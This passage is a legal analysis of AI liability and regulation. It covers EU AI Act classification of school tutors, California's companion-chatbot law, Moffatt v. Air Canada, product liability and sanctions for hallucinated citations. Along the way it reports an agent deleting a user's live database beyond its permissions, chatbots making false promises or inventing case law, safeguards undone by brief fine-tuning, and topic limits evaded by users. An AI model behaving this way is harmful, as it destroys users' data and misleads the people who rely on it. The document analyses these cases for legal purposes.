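- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
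- prepares for an assessment without materially influencing its outcome

A purpose counts as "narrow" here if the system contributes little judgement. In the Commission's examples, software that sorts school applications by year group qualifies, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not. The grade calculator in the table qualifies because it only does arithmetic on the teachers' marks. A tutor that marks answers to fraction problems doesn't qualify, even though it handles one small topic, because it has to judge each answer.

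The exemption is never available to a system that *profiles* people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their abilities or likely behaviour. A tutor that lists each pupil's weak topics and predicts what they will struggle with is probably profiling. This doesn't matter if the tutor is outside Annex III, because it then needs no exemption. But if a court took the words about steering literally, an ungraded tutor of this very common kind would fall within Annex III and would probably be high-risk, because its profiling would rule out the exemption.

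A company can't avoid the rules by dividing a marking tutor into small modules that each look procedural. The Commission assesses modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it treats systems of linked agents the same way.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Under the draft, which predates the July amendments, the provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so a school can check the entry before buying. National authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to get around the rules.

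### When a school takes on the provider's duties

A school might license a general chatbot and use it to mark exams, which the chatbot's provider never intended. The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 25* lists three ways in which someone else can become the provider of a high-risk system. They can put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The school has done the third, so it takes on the provider's duties for that system.

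The original provider must then help the school by supplying technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and giving the school access for testing. But the provider doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A school that ignores such a notice could have to meet all the duties of a provider with very little of the information it needs to do so.

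The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, so the user may take on the provider's duties when the use is high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines the purpose by what the provider intends. The European Commission's draft also leaves more of the responsibility with the provider. Under the draft, a system is already high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The school's use then wouldn't change the classification, and the original provider would keep its duties.

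A clear exclusion can therefore move the main duties from a large technology company to a school. That may be fair if the school knowingly ignored a warning, but much less so if the warning was in a document no teacher saw. It is also uncertain what counts as changing the purpose. A school that connects a chatbot to its exam system has plainly done so, but it is less clear whether a teacher who pastes in one set of exam scripts has. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises organisations to work out in advance which changes would bring new duties. For a school, the simplest precaution is to ask the supplier in writing whether marking is an intended use.

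### Does fine-tuning make someone a model provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a school that fine-tunes a general model is also unlikely to take on the duties of the company that trained it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the test is whether the modification used about a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a school fine-tunes it by going three times through 10,000 tutoring conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the school uses about two millionths of the computing the developer used. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

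The amount of computing used to change a model is a reasonable basis for deciding who should document how it was made, but a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues undid most of a model's safeguards with only ten examples, while the strongest version of Lee and colleagues' unlearning method used well over a third of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. A company that used this method to remove dangerous knowledge from a general model would probably become a model provider, but one that accidentally weakened the model's safeguards would not.

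The test applies only to duties for models. A school that runs a fine-tuned tutor under its own name is still the provider of that tutor, and must meet the duties for high-risk systems if the tutor grades pupils.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The regulation that postponed them, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the start date for the uses in Annex III, including education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

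Some older systems have longer to comply. According to the Commission's draft, the duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that replaces the language model behind its tutor every year may not get this extra time, because a new model could well count as a significant change.

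### California's test of ability

California passed SB 243 in 2025 to regulate *companion chatbots*. Operators have to make disclosures, maintain a safety protocol and report annually, and according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), they also face civil claims. The law's text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

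The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with the EU's approach. A chatbot is covered if it can meet emotional needs, even if its designer didn't intend it to. On that reading, most general-purpose language models are covered unless an exemption applies. Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, also concludes that purpose doesn't determine whether a chatbot outside the exemptions is covered.

The exemptions therefore matter a great deal to narrow deployments. ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* gives the wording of the main two. The first covers a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The second covers a video game character that gives only game-related replies and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation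 on unrelated topics. Skadden also describes an exemption for some stand-alone devices that don't sustain relationships or elicit emotional responses.

A coding assistant is probably exempt as technical assistance, and a handbook assistant fits the exemption's wording on source information. The mathematics tutor has no obvious exemption, even if it only discusses mathematics. If it has a cheerful personality, greets pupils by name and remembers their last conversation, it comes closer to the definition of a companion. Removing its memory could help more than tightening its topic limit, because the tutor would be less able to sustain a relationship.

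The game exemption depends on whether the limit works. Suppose a studio tells a talking dragon to discuss only the game, and a lonely teenager gets it to talk about self-harm. Since the dragon could discuss the subject, the studio may never have qualified for the exemption, and it may not have prepared the safety protocol that the teenager now needs. If "cannot" means that no wording will ever get a character off topic, hardly any character that runs on a general model qualifies. Even the best model in OffTopicEval let some disguised questions through. A court might accept a limit that holds in ordinary play, but relying on that would be risky. The studio would be wiser to prepare a response to messages about self-harm, as a school should for its tutor, whether or not the exemption applies.

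An exemption for chatbots "used only for" customer service is easier to satisfy, but it is unclear whose use counts. DPD offered its chatbot to help customers with parcels, and a customer used it to write a haiku. The chatbot would have qualified if only the company's use matters, but if the customer's use matters too, a company could lose the exemption because its chatbot's topic limits are weak. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, written before the bill became law, identified a substantial risk for chatbots whose functions aren't strictly limited to service or support.

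### A purpose that exists only in the terms of service

Suppose a company's terms of service restrict its "homework helper" to mathematics practice and forbid grading, but the product answers everything, including a teacher's request to grade thirty exam scripts. Under the Commission's draft, the exclusion in the terms isn't enough if the company's advertising, examples or overall presentation promote grading. This addresses only part of the problem, because the test is mostly whether the company's statements agree with each other. If all its materials describe a practice tool, the exclusion might hold even though the product grades exams on request.

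A written purpose deserves some weight because buyers learn from it what the company designed and tested the product for. Topic limits are also imperfect, and a company held responsible for every use a customer could coax out of its product would probably make it refuse far too much.

Still, a company can easily add a sentence to its terms that few users will read, and that sentence can shift heavy duties onto a school. A basic topic limit is also easy to add. With only a system prompt, the best models in OffTopicEval refused nearly all plain out-of-scope questions. A company that hasn't even tried this has a weak claim that its product is only for mathematics. Regulators could reasonably ask for test results showing that the limit holds against ordinary requests, without revoking the company's classification each time a determined user gets past it.

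Grading is an awkward case for such a test because it is so close to what a tutor should do. Telling a pupil that seven of her ten answers are right is useful feedback, and it becomes a grade only when a teacher writes it in the gradebook. A topic filter can't detect that step, and the SCOPE experiments showed that a filter can perform very badly when permitted and forbidden requests are closely related. The company could support its exclusion better by limiting access, with no connection between the tutor and the gradebook and no way for teachers to export a whole class's scores.

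## Who is liable when a restricted assistant causes harm?

A company can classify its assistant correctly under the AI Act and still be liable for harm the assistant causes. Courts decide most of these claims using rules much older than language models. The best-known decision involved a few hundred dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later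 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five required elements: the airline owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline was careless in making it, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss.

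Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers concluded that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. That wording is his summary of the airline's defence, which most retellings simplify. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

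Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He made two ten-dollar errors that lowered the award. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares adds up to $464.23, not $474.23, so his method should have produced damages of $670.88.

The decision has little formal weight. It comes from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind US courts, according to an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. The private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as a small step from older cases about pre-programmed tools.

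Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of the month in which the customer used the chatbot. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without providing a copy, so the tribunal never had to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline. A better-prepared company might do better, but the ruling's main point, that a company is responsible for its own website, would be hard to overturn.

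### Five kinds of claim

Misrepresentation is one of several routes to compensation. The details vary between countries and between US states, but the main ones are:

- *Misrepresentation*: the company carelessly made a false statement, and someone lost money by relying on it.
- *Contract*: the company broke a promise that binds it. A chatbot's promise may bind the company if the chatbot had *apparent authority*, which means that the company's own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe it could make such promises.
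- *Negligence*: the company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm.
- *Consumer protection*: the company broke a law against unfair or deceptive practices. A public authority can often enforce these laws itself.
- *Product liability*: the product was defective and caused certain kinds of harm. The maker may have to pay even if it was careful.

Suppose a shop's assistant promises a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. If the customer bought the goods because of the promise, her claim is much like Moffatt's. If she asked only after buying them, she didn't rely on the promise when she bought them, so a misrepresentation claim is weaker. She may have to argue that the promise itself binds the shop.

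Apparent authority would be a sensible test of that argument. A shop that invites customers to ask its assistant about refunds should expect them to believe the answers. By contrast, the man who got the Chevrolet chatbot to "sell" him a Tahoe for one dollar had written its instructions himself and knew that no dealer would agree. The case of a British shop's chatbot that reportedly offered a customer an 80 per cent discount falls between these two. The dispute doesn't seem to have reached a court, and the result might depend on whether the chatbot offered the discount unprompted or only after the customer had pressed for it at length.

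### A tutor's harmful reply

Suppose a pupil tells her mathematics tutor that she has been cutting herself, and its reply encourages her to continue. Her family would more likely sue the school or the supplier for negligence than for misrepresentation, which doesn't fit this case well unless the supplier told the school that its product handled such messages safely. They would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the reply and that the reply made her injury worse. The second could be very difficult to prove, because she was already in distress.

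The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, could make part of this easier. Member states write its rules into their own laws. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The pupil's family would have to prove that the tutor was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

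A product is generally defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court will probably set that standard high for a company that sells a tutor for twelve-year-olds. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that claims can now include medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances can presume that a product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. These powers matter because the family has no access to the supplier's tests.

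More than one company may be liable. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that, under the German draft law, the maker of a component can be liable if it agreed to the component's use in the product and the component caused the damage. The developer of the model inside a tutor might well fit that description. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can also become liable as its manufacturer, so a supplier that fine-tunes a model and weakens its refusals might be liable alongside the developer or in its place.

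### A deleted database

The directive would not have helped Jason Lemkin, whose live database Replit's agent deleted. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and it doesn't cover data used for work, such as his business contacts. Someone who lost family photographs to a coding agent would have a better case. It is less clear whether a freelancer who keeps client files and holiday pictures together could claim, because Legal 500 says the directive covers data not used professionally, while Eversheds Sutherland says it covers data not used *exclusively* for professional purposes.

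A business user could sue the agent's supplier for negligence, arguing that an agent building an app shouldn't have had permission to erase live records. The supplier would find it hard to defend leaving out the standard safeguards, which are cheap and well known. But many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have a contract, so the user would depend heavily on terms the supplier wrote. A user who restored everything from a backup would also have little loss to claim.

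The wrong refund is also outside the directive, which covers injury and damage to property or data but not a customer's financial loss. Consumer protection law could apply to all three examples if the company advertised its product as safer or more accurate than it was.

### When the European rules start

As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026". The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules also cover products released on 9 December. Several legal guides still give the old wording. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the new rules may apply if they are substantially modified or updated. An AI tutor sold in 2025 could therefore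 come under the new rules when its supplier replaces the underlying model.

Member states had until 9 December to pass their own laws. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, while ten others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as being at an early stage. Ireland's responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline, but it still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until national law puts the directive into effect, an injured person normally can't use it to sue another private party.

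The EU also planned a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims over harm caused by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence. In October 2026, Britain's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products. Its final report isn't due until late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

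### Blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026. The section would bar Air Canada's argument as Rivers understood it.

Under the law, the injured person still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much other people were at fault. Suppose a coding agent deletes data worth $50,000 and a jury finds the user 20 per cent responsible for ignoring a clear warning. The user would recover $40,000. The supplier can argue that the user approved the deletion, but it can't use the defence that the agent acted by itself.

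AB 316 may change the outcome of fewer cases than its publicity suggests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* notes that existing law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Even without the statute, a judge might well have rejected the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The statute mainly saves the injured person the cost of arguing against that defence.

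### What a topic limit does to a claim

A deployer that restricts its assistant can use the restriction as evidence that it took reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline gave him little reason to find otherwise. A company with written limits, test results and records of corrections would have much more evidence to offer.

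How good the limit has to be depends partly on its cost. US courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Under this test, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year and makes a wrong refund promise in one of every thousand, costing the customer $50 each time. The expected harm is $5,000 a year. If the shop could prevent nearly all of it for $2,000 by having ordinary software display the refund policy, relying on a system prompt that tells the model to be accurate would look careless. The calculation is cruder for a tutor because nobody can put a reliable price on a child's injury.

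A topic limit also makes it less reasonable for users to rely on off-topic answers. If a parcel company presents its chatbot as a way to track parcels, a customer who follows the chatbot's advice on heart medication will struggle to blame the company if that advice is wrong. The company's case is weaker if the chatbot readily answers medical questions without a warning, because users can't see the system prompt and have to judge the limit by what the chatbot does.

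People have more reason to trust a narrow assistant on its own subject, as shopkeepers had with New York City's business chatbot. The Mondaq article on chatbots compares a public page that gives office hours with an assistant inside a customer's account that greets her by name and tells her when her payment is due. She has much better reason to rely on the assistant. A general warning that answers may contain errors does less to protect the company if the rest of the product encourages customers to trust it.

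A written limit can also show that the deployer foresaw the danger. If the system prompt forbids the assistant to promise refunds, the customer's lawyer can use that rule to show that the company knew the assistant might promise one. Logs of earlier failures that nobody acted on would be more damaging to the company. Writing less down seems a poor way to avoid this problem. Wrong promises by chatbots are so well known that a court would probably call them foreseeable anyway, and a company without records couldn't show what it did to prevent them.

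Refusing to answer can cause harm as well. If a bank's assistant treats "That transfer was not mine" as off-topic, the message may never reach the fraud department. In the US, Regulation E requires a bank to follow set procedures once it receives valid notice, written or spoken, of an error in an electronic transfer. Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its content and on the bank's procedures. Regulation Z, which covers formal billing disputes on credit accounts, is stricter and generally requires the customer to write to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement with the error. A customer could miss that deadline if a chatbot wrongly tells her it has opened a dispute. A bank should test whether its assistant passes such messages on despite its topic limit, and a school should do the same for messages about self-harm.

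### A right to reach a person

In October 2026 New York City proposed rules that would make some of these failures unlawful in themselves. The rules cover all automated customer service, including telephone menus and scripted chatbots. According to the National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, a business would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. It would also have to offer a one-step transfer to a person, or instructions for reaching one if nobody is free. The law would presume that a business offering neither was acting deceptively until it proved otherwise.

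The proposal also targets businesses that advertise customer service but respond with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information", as quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Over-refusal could therefore be a legal problem. If an assistant refuses a legitimate question about a customer's bill because of a topic limit, the refusal might count as unresponsive unless it comes with a button that connects the customer to someone who can help.

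Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026) lists the fines as $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones within two years. It also reports, citing Bloomberg Law, that the rules wouldn't apply to airlines or national banks, so they wouldn't help a New Yorker in Moffatt's position. Steven Fulop, who heads a business group in the city, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. That's a fair question about the standard for useful answers, but a much weaker objection to requiring a transfer button, since it's easy to check whether the button exists.

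California has already passed a narrower law, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that these businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but they may be able to cite a violation in a claim under the state's unfair competition law.

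### Who pays in the end

The customer usually claims against the company she dealt with, and that company may then try to recover the money from its suppliers. The Chevrolet dealership, for instance, could have tried to recover money from Fullpath, and Fullpath from OpenAI. Contracts between such companies commonly allocate the cost through indemnities and liability caps. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, and a *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other.

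Suppose an assistant gives 2,000 customers the same wrong answer and the deployer has to pay each of them $650, or $1.3 million in total. If the contract capped the developer's liability at the $60,000 in fees the deployer paid that year, the deployer would bear at least $1.24 million. It might bear the full amount if the contract also excluded claims about inaccurate answers. Such a cap would hurt a small user even more. If a cap had limited Lemkin to what he had paid Replit, he could have recovered only about $600 for his database.

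These clauses divide the cost between the companies that signed them. They don't take away the rights of an injured pupil who signed nothing, and under the new directive a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her. A school should check which claims an indemnity covers, because one limited to copyright won't help with a claim about self-harm. An insurance policy for professional mistakes may not cover injury, one for injury may not cover lost data, and either could exclude harm from AI. The deployer should describe the assistant to its insurer, including what it can access, and get written confirmation of what the policy covers.

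### The user's own duty to check

Courts expect lawyers to double-check a chatbot's answers, though Rivers didn't expect that of an airline passenger. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mostly because they had defended the false cases instead of correcting them.

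Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had about 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The list includes people who represented themselves and cases that ended without a penalty, so the total isn't the number of lawyers punished. Readers also send in cases, so some of the threefold growth may come from better reporting.

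Penalties have become heavier. An Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 in December 2025. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false citations after the court challenged him. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in October.

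Using a tool built for law doesn't remove this duty. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the invented material came from general chatbots. It adds that specialised tools seem more reliable but still make mistakes, as the 2024 tests of Westlaw and Lexis+ showed. A lawyer who pays a penalty might try to recover the money from the tool's vendor, but the vendor could reply that reading the cases was the lawyer's job. A shop would find it much harder to use that argument against a customer who asked about a refund.
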